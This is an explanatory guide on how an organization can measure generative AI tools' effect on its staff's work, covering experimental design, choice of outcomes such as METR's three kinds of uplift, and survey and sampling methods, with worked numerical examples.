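# How to measure AI's effect on work inside one organization

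## What the measurement has to establish

Organizations that give their staff generative AI tools, such as chat assistants and coding agents, usually want to know whether the tools have improved the work. Answering this requires causal inference, which means separating the tools' effect from the effects of everything else that changed over the same period. The methods come mostly from medicine and economics, where researchers compare people who received a treatment with similar people who did not. A single organization can use most of these methods, although it has fewer people to study than a large clinical trial and has to keep its business running during the study.

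Suppose a firm gives an AI assistant to all 500 of its employees, and six months later output per employee is 8% higher. That increase alone shows little about the assistant's effect, because the firm may also have won larger orders, come out of its slow season or fixed a bad database. To measure the effect, the firm would need to compare actual output with what the same 500 people would have produced in the same six months without the assistant. That hypothetical output is called the *counterfactual*, and nobody can observe it. If output per employee would have grown by 5% anyway, the assistant contributed about 3 of the 8 percentage points, and if it would have fallen by 2%, the assistant contributed about 10 points.

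The assumption about what would have happened without AI can matter more than anything else in the analysis. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code, rose from 21.2 per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, an increase of 109%. When the researchers compared each developer with their own earlier record and with colleagues in the same month, their main estimate of the gain from AI was 46%. Two alternative estimators, which use only developers who had not yet adopted AI as the comparison, put the average gain at roughly 14% and 18%, and neither was clearly distinguishable from zero. The researchers think these last two understate a gain that grows with use.

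### Who gets the tool

The usual remedy is to compare people who get the tool (the *treatment group*) with people who do not (the *control group*), using the control group's output as an estimate of the counterfactual. This works only if the two groups would have done about equally well without the tool. Suppose the firm had bought 250 licences and given them to volunteers. If the volunteers already produced 6% more than their colleagues, the firm could compare the groups six months later and credit the tool with a 6% gain even if the tool had no effect. This error is called a *selection effect*. It arises when the people or tasks being compared differ in ways that affect the result.

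Motivated and able staff often adopt first. At the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters had out-produced other developers by nearly two standard deviations before they used the tools. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2024), a survey of 18,000 Danish workers, found that ChatGPT users had earned slightly more even before it existed, and *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that work motivation strongly predicts adoption. But the bias can also run the other way. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that, among customer service agents at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, those with lower customer ratings used the assistant more. An analyst therefore cannot correct for the bias simply by lowering the estimate.

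A lottery solves the problem. If the firm draws 250 of its 500 employees at random, the two groups will be roughly equal in enthusiasm, talent and every other trait, including those nobody recorded.

Britain's Department for Business and Trade came close to having such a comparison in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It had 1,000 licences for Microsoft's office assistant and gave about 70% to volunteers and the rest to staff drawn at random. It could have compared the staff drawn with similar colleagues who were not. Instead it ran what it called an evaluation without a counterfactual. This relied mainly on a one-week diary, returned by 32% of licence holders, in which they estimated how long each task would have taken without the tool. The department found small time savings on most tasks and no evidence that these had improved productivity. But the design could hardly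 have detected a modest productivity gain, so there may have been one despite the lack of evidence.

### Access and use

A lottery settles who is offered the tool. It does not settle who uses it, and the two give different answers.

Suppose the firm runs its lottery, and after six months the treatment group's output is 4% higher than the control group's. In the treatment group, 70% of people use the assistant, while 30% of the control group use something similar, perhaps through personal accounts. The 4% is the *effect of access*, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect. It is the average difference between people who were offered the tool and people who weren't, whether or not they use it.

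The *effect of use* takes one more step. About 30% of staff would use AI with or without the offer, and another 30% would ignore it either way. These people behave the same in both groups, so they cannot account for any of the difference. The whole 4% has to come from the remaining 40%, who use the tool because the firm offered it:

effect of use = effect of access / (share using in treatment group − share using in control group) = 4% / (0.7 − 0.3) = 10%

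Statisticians call this the local average treatment effect. It is "local" because the 10% describes only the 40% whose behaviour the offer changed. The gain may be larger or smaller for enthusiasts who already had their own accounts, and for refusers if someone persuaded them.

The division also assumes that access matters only through use, and that the offer puts nobody off using AI. Suppose the licence comes with a training day that raises everyone's output by 1 point, including people who never open the assistant. Then only 3 points come from use, and the effect of use is 3 / 0.4 = 7.5%. Ni and colleagues could probe the first assumption in their four-week experiment with 5,940 Alibaba agents. Access cut the time needed to identify a customer's problem by 7.9%. Agents with access used the tool's suggestions in about 29% of their chats on an average day, and the estimated cut from using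 them in every chat, rather than in none, was 27.6%. About 18% of the agents with access never used the tool, and the researchers found no significant change in their work, as one would expect if access alone had no effect.

"Use" also needs a definition, because the estimated effect can change a lot depending on which one is chosen. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) randomized access to the same Microsoft assistant among 7,137 workers at 66 firms. Access reduced time spent on email by 1.3 hours a week. For regular users, those who used the tool in at least half the weeks, the estimated reduction was 3.6 hours. Over 90% of workers with access tried the tool at least once, so if a single try counted as use, the estimate would be only about 1.4 hours. The 3.6-hour estimate is probably somewhat too high, because the calculation attributes occasional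 users' savings to regular users.

AI use in the control group is hard to prevent and sometimes hard to detect. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an online experiment in which an estimated 13% of the control group used AI. The researchers had direct evidence for 6% and inferred the other 7% from sudden jumps in word count. Such use makes the measured effect of access smaller than it would be if the control group had no AI.

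### How sure the answer is

The firm's 4% comes from one draw of the lottery, and another draw would have given a somewhat different number. A *confidence interval*, usually stated at 95%, is the range of effect sizes compatible with the data. If the firm repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true effect.

The interval's width depends on how many people take part and how much their output varies. If the standard deviation of output between employees is 17% of the average and each group has 250 people, the standard error of the difference is 17 × √(1/250 + 1/250), or about 1.5 points. The interval extends roughly two standard errors to each side, from 1% to 7%. Dividing by 0.4 gives an effect of use between 2.5% and 17.5%. If the standard deviation is 30% instead, the interval for access runs from about −1% to 9%, and the firm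 cannot rule out that its assistant had no effect. Comparing each employee with their own earlier output usually narrows the range, which is why Dillon and colleagues did it even though they had a lottery.

Large experiments can still be imprecise. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* pools experiments on 4,867 developers at three companies and reports a 26% increase in completed tasks among users of a coding assistant. The standard error is 10.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%.

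A confidence interval accounts only for random error. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, has run experiments in which open-source developers do some tasks with AI and some without (METR, 2026). In early 2025, AI made tasks take 19% longer, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. In a later round, the estimate for newly recruited developers was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. But between 30% and 50% of developers in that round said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than its estimate. The interval could not account for this because it was computed only from the remaining tasks.

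### Three ways to be wrong

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 researchers who had run studies of how AI changes human performance, and groups their difficulties into three categories from social science. These categories cover the ways a measurement can fail: it can count the wrong thing, compare unlike groups, or produce results that don't apply to other staff, tools or dates.

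Counting the wrong thing is a failure of *construct validity*. At the company He and colleagues studied, the pull-request count roughly doubled, but so did the load on each reviewer, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The company had chosen to measure the pull-request count, which captured neither of these other changes. At Alibaba, chats got shorter and customers gave better ratings, but just as many of them came back within three days with the same problem. Whether the assistant worked depends on which of these outcomes the firm cares about.

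Comparing unlike groups is a failure of *internal validity*. Selection is the familiar cause, but random assignment only makes groups alike at the start. Afterwards people drop out, colleagues share tips, and control staff find their own tools. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted this with a drug trial, where control patients would struggle to get the drug.

A result may be right for the people studied but wrong for everyone else, which is a failure of *external validity*. A study by He and colleagues found a 44% gain in code repositories created since 2022 and a gain of about 12%, not statistically significant, in older ones. Dillon and colleagues note that the firms in their study may have recruited enthusiasts, and even so, average use by firm ranged from 6% of weeks to 75%. When a study took place matters as much as who took part. The Alibaba experiment took place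 in early 2024 and the Microsoft one ended that October, with tools several generations behind those on sale now. A supplier may also update a model halfway through an experiment without telling anyone. Any figure a firm obtains will soon be out of date, so the budget should allow for measuring again.

### What the answer is for

A firm deciding whether to *buy licences* needs to know the effect of giving employees access, because it pays whether or not they use the tool. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) makes the same point about education, where an institution can permit AI but cannot force students to use it. The firm then has to compare the value of the effect with the price. If an employee costs $150,000 a year and produces output worth the same amount, a 4% gain is worth $6,000 a year. That would not cover the spending at He and colleagues' company,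 where one coding tool had reached $856 per developer per month by April 2026, or about $10,300 a year.

*Redesigning work* calls for measuring whole teams and following work from the person who used the tool to the reviewer or customer who receives it. Dillon and colleagues found that workers spent less time on email, which they can reorganize alone, but found no change in meetings, which require coordination with others. The median participant had one close colleague with the tool, so the experiment could not show what happens when a whole department changes its habits.

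Hours saved are a poor guide to *staffing* unless they lead to more finished work of the same quality. Averages can also hide harm to some workers. Alibaba's lower-rated agents improved with the assistant, while the top fifth received worse ratings and more repeat contacts. In *The Enterprise AI Playbook*, Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026) warn that many firms default to measures of efficiency, often headcount reduction, and neglect quality and revenue. They also advise choosing indicators before deployment because, they say, firms that do so are more likely to demonstrate value. Their 51 cases are all successes, so they cannot support that comparison, but the advice is still sound because a firm that chooses its measure afterwards can pick whichever one improved.

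*Protecting skills* needs a different kind of test, because output figures collected while people have the tool cannot detect deskilling, a fall in how well they work without it.

### Where the evidence can come from

Surveys are quick and can cover things that no system records. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they were creating with AI, because time saved can mislead when people take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. But respondents have to guess what value they would have created without AI, and how fast they feel they work can differ from their measured speed.

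Software records telemetry automatically, so collecting it takes no staff time. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) recommends using it to measure teams and never individuals, because scoring individuals would amount to surveillance and erode the trust that reliable data depend on. Usage records don't show how the work would have gone without AI. METR (2026) analyzed transcripts from seven of its own staff and estimated that AI-assisted tasks went 1.5 to 13 times faster, but treated those figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain.

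Experiments estimate how work would have gone without the tool, but they require withholding it from some staff. Unplanned changes, such as an outage or a rollout that reaches one office before another, sometimes allow the same comparison without an experiment. An expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called phased rollouts an underused opportunity, since companies often deploy in stages anyway.

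| Method | Cost | Speed | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys | Low | Days to weeks | What staff use AI for, and what they believe it does for them |
| Telemetry | Low where logs already exist | Continuous | Who uses the tool and how recorded work changes, but not why |
| Experiments | High | Weeks to months | The effect of access and, with usage records, the effect of use |
| Unplanned changes | Low, apart from the analysis | Depends on when a change happens | The effect of access, if the timing had nothing to do with who was keen or able |

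## Deciding what to count: time, volume and value

The question "how much faster are we with AI?" has more than one correct answer. AI speeds up some tasks a great deal and others hardly at all, and people respond by changing which tasks they do, which is called *task substitution*. The answer then depends on whether the firm times the work people used to do or the work they do now. Neither figure measures how much more the work is worth.

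In a note of May 2026, METR separated these answers by defining three kinds of *uplift*, the factor by which AI raises a person's output or cuts the time a task takes:

- *Uplift on old tasks* is the time a typical day's work took before AI, divided by the time the same work takes with AI.
- *Uplift on new tasks* is the time today's work would have taken without AI, divided by the time it takes now. "New" covers everything people choose to do once AI is available, including tasks they still do by hand.
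- *Uplift in value* is the value of what people now produce in a day, divided by the value of what they produced before.

### An engineer's day

In METR's example, a software engineer has eight hours to write documents and pull requests. Before AI, each document or pull request takes an hour, and the engineer writes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The engineer still spends four hours on each activity, and so produces four documents and eight pull requests.

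The old day's work took eight hours and would now take six:

uplift on old tasks = (4 × 1 + 4 × 1) / (4 × 1 + 4 × ½) = 8 / 6 = 1.33, or +33%

The new day's work takes eight hours and would have taken twelve without AI:

uplift on new tasks = (4 × 1 + 8 × 1) / (4 × 1 + 8 × ½) = 12 / 8 = 1.5, or +50%

Value needs a rule for what documents and pull requests are worth together. METR takes the square root of one number times the other, so that an extra pull request is worth more when there are plenty of documents to go with it. (Under this rule the engineer does best by splitting the day equally, however fast either task becomes.)

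uplift in value = √(4 × 8) / √(4 × 4) = 5.66 / 4 = 1.41, or +41%

These three figures are fairly close, but the gaps between them widen as the speedup grows. In METR's second case, a pull request took five hours before AI and takes one hour now, while a document takes one hour in both periods. The engineer used to produce 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day, and now produces 4 of each. The old day's work would take 4.8 hours with AI instead of 8, and the new day's work would have taken 24 hours without it. Value rises from √(4 × 0.8), or 1.79, to 4.

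| | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | +33% | +67% |
| Uplift in value | +41% | +124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | +50% | +200% |
| Number of pull requests | +100% | +400% |

The last row is the one a software dashboard would display, and it overstates the gain in value more than any of the others.

### Why value usually lies in the middle

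With AI, the engineer in the first case could have kept the old mix and produced a third more of each, or 5.33 documents and 5.33 pull requests, which would have been worth a third more. The engineer chose a different mix, presumably because it was worth more, so value must have risen by at least 33%.

The upper limit follows from the choice the engineer made before AI. In eight hours, the engineer could have produced two-thirds of the new mix, or 2.67 documents and 5.33 pull requests, worth 3.77, but preferred four of each, worth 4. The full new mix is worth 1.5 times 3.77, so it cannot be worth more than 1.5 times the old day's work.

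*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the result for any number of tasks. It assumes that people divide their time to produce the most value, and that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. The second assumption will often be only roughly true in an office, since a minister who can read five briefings a day gains little from receiving ten.

Value here can be profit, revenue or anything else the person is trying to maximize. When value has no natural unit, Cunningham and Whitfill measure it in time, by asking how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI. For the engineer in the first case, the answer is 11.3 hours, again 41% more than eight. METR asked the technical workers in its survey a version of this question.

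Where value falls between the limits depends on how readily people can switch between tasks. If every pull request needed its own document, the engineer could not change the mix, and all three measures would be +33%. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) calculates the effect on output when AI makes people five times faster at tasks that used to take 10% of their time. Output rises by about 9% if they must keep tasks in fixed proportions, by 17.5% if they keep spending 10% of their time on those tasks, and by 40% if they can switch fairly easily. If the 10% was measured after AI arrived, the order reverses, from 40% for fixed proportions down to 9% for easy switching. A firm should therefore record how staff divide their time both before and after the rollout.

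### Tasks people do because they have become cheap

The gap between value and uplift on new tasks is widest for work that nobody would have done without AI. METR calls such work "Cadillac tasks", after Cunningham's comparison with a Cadillac whose price falls to that of a Toyota. Someone who would otherwise have bought the Toyota is better off, but by less than the original difference in price.

METR's survey report gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of the week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. In a 40-hour week, the uplift on new tasks is (36 + 120) / 40, or 3.9. But if the website is worth no more than four hours of the academic's ordinary work, the week has produced no extra value. If the website would have taken 300 times as long by hand, the uplift would be about 31 and the value would be the same. This is why Cunningham and Whitfill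 say that the measure can overstate the gain by any factor. They add that not having done a task before is evidence that it was worth less than the time it would have taken. The same caution applies to the speedups in METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), which cover only work that staff chose to do with AI.

Such tasks can be a large share of AI use. Anthropic (2025) reported a survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27% of the work they did with its AI model, Claude, would not otherwise have been done. This included nice-to-have work, such as interactive dashboards, and useful but tedious work, such as documentation and tests. Small repairs that people usually put off may also add up. So a firm can't simply leave new tasks out of its count.

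The Department for Business and Trade came close to doing that in its Copilot pilot. Staff recorded in a diary whether they had used the tool's output, and whether they had done the task only because they had the tool. If the output went unused or the task was new, the department counted all the time spent as a loss. This adjustment cut the average saving on data analysis from 2.0 hours per task to 0.6, and on brainstorming from 2.1 to 0.5. Generating images went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of 0.5. The unadjusted figures count a new task as saving all the time it would have taken by hand, while the adjusted ones give it no value. Both assumptions are extreme, so it is more honest to report the two figures together as a range.

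Counting output raises the same problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, reasoned that if researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, the square-root rule implies √8, or about 2.8 times as much research output. The true figure would be lower if the extra code is verbose, barely useful or written because writing it has become fun. Verbosity is plausible, since developers' completed pull requests in METR's early-2025 experiment added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed.

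### When the order breaks

The ordering depends on people choosing their tasks well, and they choose based on how much they think AI speeds up their work. In the same experiment, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. Suppose the engineer's manager wrongly believes that AI speeds up writing documents and asks the engineer to spend six hours a day on them. The engineer produces six documents and, in the remaining two hours, four pull requests. Uplift on old tasks is still +33%, but uplift on new tasks falls to +25% and uplift in value to +22%.

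Learning can have a similar effect. Staff may spend the first month trying AI on tasks where it slows them down, because they expect to improve. That can be sensible, but figures from that month will understate the eventual gain.

Badly drawn task boundaries cause a less visible error. If an office spends ten hours a week on memos, including one hour on routine memos that AI can draft in a fifth of the time, AI saves 48 minutes on the existing work. An analyst who treats all memos as one task and applies the fivefold speedup to all ten hours will report a saving of eight hours. METR makes this criticism of an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory of Anthropic. They applied time savings from individual Claude conversations to whole occupational tasks, but people may have brought Claude mainly the parts it does fastest.

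### Choosing the outcomes

A firm can avoid most of these errors by settling a few things in order, before it collects any data.

1. *Name the decision.* If the question is whether the existing workload needs fewer hours, uplift on old tasks is the right measure. If it is whether licences are worth their price, the firm needs value. Uplift on new tasks is useful mainly as a ceiling.
2. *List the tasks.* The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in 2025, advises documenting business as usual before launch, and warns that baselines are hard to set where AI enables entirely new activities. The list should therefore separate work that arrives from outside, such as customer enquiries, from work that staff can multiply at will. Cunningham suggests asking people which tasks they would do with and without AI, or adding a few minutes' artificial delay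 to each task to see which ones they drop.
3. *Choose one main outcome, with its unit and period.* "Productivity" is too vague, whereas "problems solved per paid hour over eight weeks" can be counted. With ten independent outcomes and a tool that does nothing, the chance that at least one looks statistically significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.
4. *Add a quality outcome and a harm outcome,* and say how much worse either may get before the firm would reject a gain in the main one.
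5. *Write it all down, date it and store it* before data arrive, including who will be compared with whom and which records will be left out.

The last step, writing down the analysis plan in advance, is easy to skip. Blumenau, Nila and Rigterink (2026), in *Transparency in Government Evaluation Research*, recommend it to British government departments because it leaves less room to adjust the analysis once the results are known and protects analysts from pressure to change their methods when the findings are unflattering. They consider a short internal plan enough for a small evaluation. Plans may change if circumstances do, provided someone records the change and the reason.

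The plan has to be specific to be of much use. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomized trials in 15 economics journals for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one looks significant. Trials that were only registered in advance showed no less p-hacking than the rest, but those with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less. Careful researchers may be more likely to write complete plans, so the plans may not account for the whole difference, but writing one takes little enough work to be worth doing anyway.

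### Three workplaces

The outcomes below are examples of what such a plan might contain.

| | Support desk | Software team | Policy office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Buy licences for all agents? | Extend coding agents to other teams? | Take on a new subject without hiring? |
| Main outcome | Problems solved with no repeat contact within 7 days, per paid hour, over 8 weeks | Value points of accepted work, per developer, over a quarter | Staff hours per approved briefing, over 3 months |
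| Quality | Customer rating | Defects reported within 30 days of release | Grades from readers who don't know which briefings used AI |
| Harm | Wrong advice that costs a customer money | Extra hours worked by reviewers | False statements that reach a minister or the public |

On a *support desk*, customers determine how many problems arrive. Agents have little room to substitute one kind of work for another, so the three measures should give similar results. The main danger is counting chats. If 100 customers have a problem and 20 come back once, the desk handles 120 chats. If hasty answers bring 40 back, it handles 140, which is 17% more chats for the same number of customers helped.

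A *software team* has the most room to substitute. To correct for this, the product manager can give every proposed piece of work value points before anyone decides how to build it, and score unplanned work by the same rule. The points will be rough, but a dashboard nobody needed will still score low. Counting points per quarter also avoids timing individual tasks, which METR found difficult in its later experiment because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. Some developers also said that code quality, or the amount of tests and documentation they wrote, differed depending on whether they could use AI, so the same task did not always result in the same product.

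A *policy office* that wants to know whether its advice has improved will have to grade its briefings, because hours saved don't measure quality. The Department for Business and Trade asked staff what they did with the time they saved, and heard of strategic work, training sessions and lunchtime walks, but it collected little data on whether the savings had led to more or better work. Hours saved are easier to interpret when they cover a fixed list of tasks. A trial at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks, according to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*. That is close to a measure of uplift on old tasks, and suits an office that wants to know how much of its present work it could do in less time.

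## Asking staff: surveys and interviews

The quickest way to find out how AI has changed people's work is to ask them. A questionnaire can reach a whole organization within a week. But managers most want to know how much AI has helped, and to answer that, each person has to estimate how their work would have gone without it.

### What only staff can report

A usage log shows that someone stopped opening the assistant in March, but not why. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) describes a software firm where a staff member interviewed colleagues in eleven teams. Some didn't trust AI's output, and some were unsure whether they could give it sensitive information. Of 65 people who answered a question about AI policy, 41 knew of no policy and 18 were unclear about its details. Frequent users were nearly as likely as the rest not to know what rules, if any, applied to them (86% against 97%),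 so confusion about the rules probably doesn't explain who used AI.

Staff can also report work they avoid. Only by asking developers did METR learn that they were keeping some tasks out of its experiment. People who gave up on AI are easy to miss too. A questionnaire that the polling company Ipsos (2026) ran for the research group Epoch AI had separate answers for people who had tried AI for a task and stopped, and for people who had never tried it.

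Interviews help most when nobody yet knows what to ask in a survey. For *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 developers at the bank BNY Mellon about what productivity with a coding assistant meant to them. Some answers were about speed, but others were about mental strain, whether developers were still building expertise, and whether they felt the code was their own. Eleven people are too few to show how common these concerns are, so the next step is to ask about them in a survey.

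### Why the estimates go wrong

To say how much time AI saved on a task, a person needs to know how long the task took and how long it would have taken without AI. Few people time their tasks, and everyone has to estimate the time without AI. People may remember a draft that appeared in ten seconds better than the half hour they spent correcting it. After a year with the tool, they may have forgotten how long the task takes by hand.

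Staff can overestimate or underestimate how much AI speeds up their work. Developers in METR's early-2025 trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which developers with an early version of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished a programming task 55.8% faster than those without it. Those with the tool underestimated their gain, according to *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026). A firm therefore can't correct its survey by subtracting a standard amount from every answer.

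Some survey questions don't let staff report clearly that AI has made their work worse. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a review of research on coding assistants, counted 71% of results based on perceptions as positive, against 55% of objective ones. The two sets cover different outcomes, so the gap doesn't measure exaggeration. The reviewers point out that someone who disagrees with a statement like "AI has improved my productivity" may mean that nothing changed or that things got worse. People also tend to agree with statements whatever they think, as *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) notes. At BNY Mellon, the possible answers on time saved ran from none to over two hours a week, so staff couldn't report losing time. A scale from "much slower" to "much faster", with "no change" in the middle, lets staff report a loss and doesn't ask them to agree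 with a statement.

Asking staff whether they like the tool is no substitute for asking how much time it saves them. In the same BNY Mellon survey, which 2,989 developers answered, 86% were satisfied with Copilot, yet about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between the two answers was 0.34, so either one accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other.

People may also give the answer that makes them look good. For *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) asked 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers'. KQED reported that the answers differed by 30 percentage points, so students may have hidden their own use, overestimated their peers', or both. Where an employer promotes AI, staff may instead feel pressure to exaggerate their use, a possibility raised in an interview with Imas in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students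 Lie About Using AI*. Special techniques for getting honest answers can backfire by confusing people or making a question seem more sensitive, according to *The Social Desirability Atlas*. Telling staff briefly and plainly who will see their answers is probably a better start.

### METR's questions about value

The most careful attempt to get a single figure for a person's whole job is a survey that METR ran from February to April 2026. Of the 349 respondents, 129 were academics or doctoral students and 87 were software engineers. Most of the others were researchers, founders or managers. METR asked one question about speed, meaning how much longer their tasks would take without AI, and three about value. The Financial Times' *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?* printed the wording of those three:

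| Question | What it measures | An answer that means 2x |
|---|---|---|
| How many months would it have taken without AI "to deliver equally valuable work to that which you delivered last month"? | Uplift in value, counted in time | Two months |
| If the team replaced you with "people just like you (same skills, same knowledge)" but without AI, "how many copies of you would it need to hire?" | Uplift in value, counted in staff | Two copies |
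| "What fraction of the value you currently deliver" could you produce if you lost AI tools? | Value that doesn't depend on AI; dividing 1 by the answer gives the uplift | One half |

The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for the three value questions. Task substitution would make the speed figure higher than the value figures, but METR had expected a wider gap.

One of the newsletter's writers, a data columnist, tried the questions on his own job. He thought his last month's work would have taken an extra week without AI, or about 25% more time. That matched his guess that he could produce 80% of the value in the same time without it, since 1 / 0.8 is 1.25. But he considered only three of the five extra days critical to the quality of his work. The other two were for additions that readers might not have missed. If those additions were worth nothing, equally valuable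 work would have taken only three more days, or about 15% more time in a month of 20 working days, so the answer depends on how strictly someone reads "equally valuable".

METR checked whether the answers to its overlapping questions agreed. The answers about months and about fractions should have implied the same uplift, but they differed noticeably. METR also expected higher numbers for copies than for months, because several people sharing a job must coordinate, but it found no clear sign of this. Still, the value measures were moderately correlated. METR also gave each response points for anomalies, such as working time that added up to 150% or more, or answers on months and copies that differed at least threefold. It removed the worst 10 of 359 responses, although about two-thirds of respondents had at least one anomaly. These checks catch careless answers, but someone who overrates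 AI by the same factor in every answer will pass them.

Two other findings gave reason to doubt the size of the estimates. METR's own staff reported lower gains in value than any other group. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff knew about its earlier findings on overestimation and adjusted their answers closer to the truth, but they may have adjusted too far, or may do different work. METR also reviewed seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

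### Asking about one task at a time

A single figure for the whole job hides the tasks on which AI wastes time. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,106 employed adults, which asked separately about ten kinds of task, such as analyzing data and maintaining records. Workers reported saving time in 37% of cases where AI did part of a task and in 53% of cases where it did most or all of it. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took more time than before.

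Epoch notes that people may have spent more time on a task because they did more of it, so that last figure does not show that AI slowed them down. Respondents reported their weekly hours on each kind of task, both now and before they used AI for it, and Epoch's figures appear to come from comparing the two. Suppose an analyst used to spend four hours a week on four analyses. AI halves the time for each, and the analyst now does twelve in six hours. The survey would record this as more time, although each analysis takes half as long.

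The answers were also in broad bands, one of which ran from one hour to five. A fall from 5.5 hours to 4.5 would register, but a larger fall from 4.5 to 1.5 would not. A firm can avoid both problems by asking how many analyses people did and roughly how many minutes each took.

It is better still to ask about a single piece of work. The interviewer at Verì's firm asked each person for a recent concrete task. A firm could ask for the *most recent* one, because people left to choose may pick a success:

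- What was the last briefing you finished, and did you use AI for any of it?
- How long did it take, including writing prompts and checking the output?
- Would you have written it without AI?
- If so, would it have taken more time, less time or about the same, and by how many minutes?

The third question separates old work from new. Without it, the answers measure uplift on new tasks, which can be much larger than the gain in value. The same problem affects the question in the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) about how many more hours people would have needed to finish their work without AI. The most common answer, from 31% of users, was one to two hours.

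### People who do not answer

About 2% of the people METR emailed took its survey, although the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. METR suspects that people who finish such a survey have thought about AI more than most or have unusual views on it. Company surveys usually get higher response rates, but the same selection effect can distort their results.

Suppose 200 of a firm's 500 employees use the assistant regularly and would report saving three hours a week, while the other 300 would report saving half an hour. Regular users find the survey more interesting, so 60% of them answer, compared with 20% of the rest.

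| | Regular users | Everyone else | All staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Hours saved per week, if everyone answered | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Number who answer | 120 | 60 | 180 |
| Hours saved per week, among those who answer | 3 | 0.5 | 2.17 |

The survey gives an average of (120 × 3 + 60 × 0.5) / 180, or 2.17 hours. This is 44% too high, even though every answer is accurate, because regular users make up two-thirds of respondents but only 40% of staff. If usage records show how many regular users there are, the firm can weight the two groups by their true sizes and get the correct average: 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5 hours.

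Weighting works only if the people who answered resemble those in the same group who did not. If the 80 regular users who did not answer save two hours each rather than three, the true average is 1.34 hours, but the weighted estimate is still 1.5. To correct for this, the organization can pick perhaps 40 of the 320 non-respondents at random and follow up in person with two or three questions. It can then use their average, which should be close to 0.9 hours in this case, as the estimate for all 320.

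### Running the survey

1. Interview about ten people from different teams, and use what they raise to write the questions. At Verì's firm the interviewer made no recordings, sometimes paraphrased answers and did not return the notes for correction, so nobody could later check them. A recording, if people agree to it, solves this.
2. Invite all staff, including people without a licence and people who dislike the tool. Keep the questionnaire short, since many of METR's respondents complained of fatigue. An invented product in the list of AI tools helps to identify people who tick boxes without reading, a device that Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) also uses.
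3. Run the first wave before the rollout, and ask how long current tasks take. A firm that skips this has to rely on memory, as Anthropic did when its *Claude at Work Survey* asked staff about their AI use twelve months earlier.
4. Ask managers separately about their teams' output. METR recommends giving priority to managers or productivity researchers, who it thinks may give less biased answers. Managers see more of the finished work but less of the time that went into it, so the firm should report the two sets of answers side by side. They may well disagree. In research covered by Fortune (2026), firms expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected a 0.5% increase.
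5. Repeat the survey with the same people and the same wording. In ten of Verì's teams, the top of a scale for frequency of use read "Most working days", and 55% of respondents chose one of the top two scores. The remaining team had a different form with a different label, and 94% did so. Nobody can tell how much of that gap came from the form.
6. Have someone outside the management line hold the key that links each person's answers across waves, and publish no results for groups smaller than about ten. In a team of five, one person's answer moves the result by 20 points, and colleagues may guess whose it was.
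7. Check a random subsample against records, with those people's consent.

Checking staff estimates against records can change the result considerably. Suppose staff say their latest report took 2 hours with AI and would have taken 4 without it. If timesheets show it took 2.5 hours, the saving falls from 2 hours to 1.5. Timesheets cannot show how long the same report would have taken without AI. But if similar reports took 3.2 hours on average before the rollout, the saving is only about 0.7 hours, provided reports have not become harder since.

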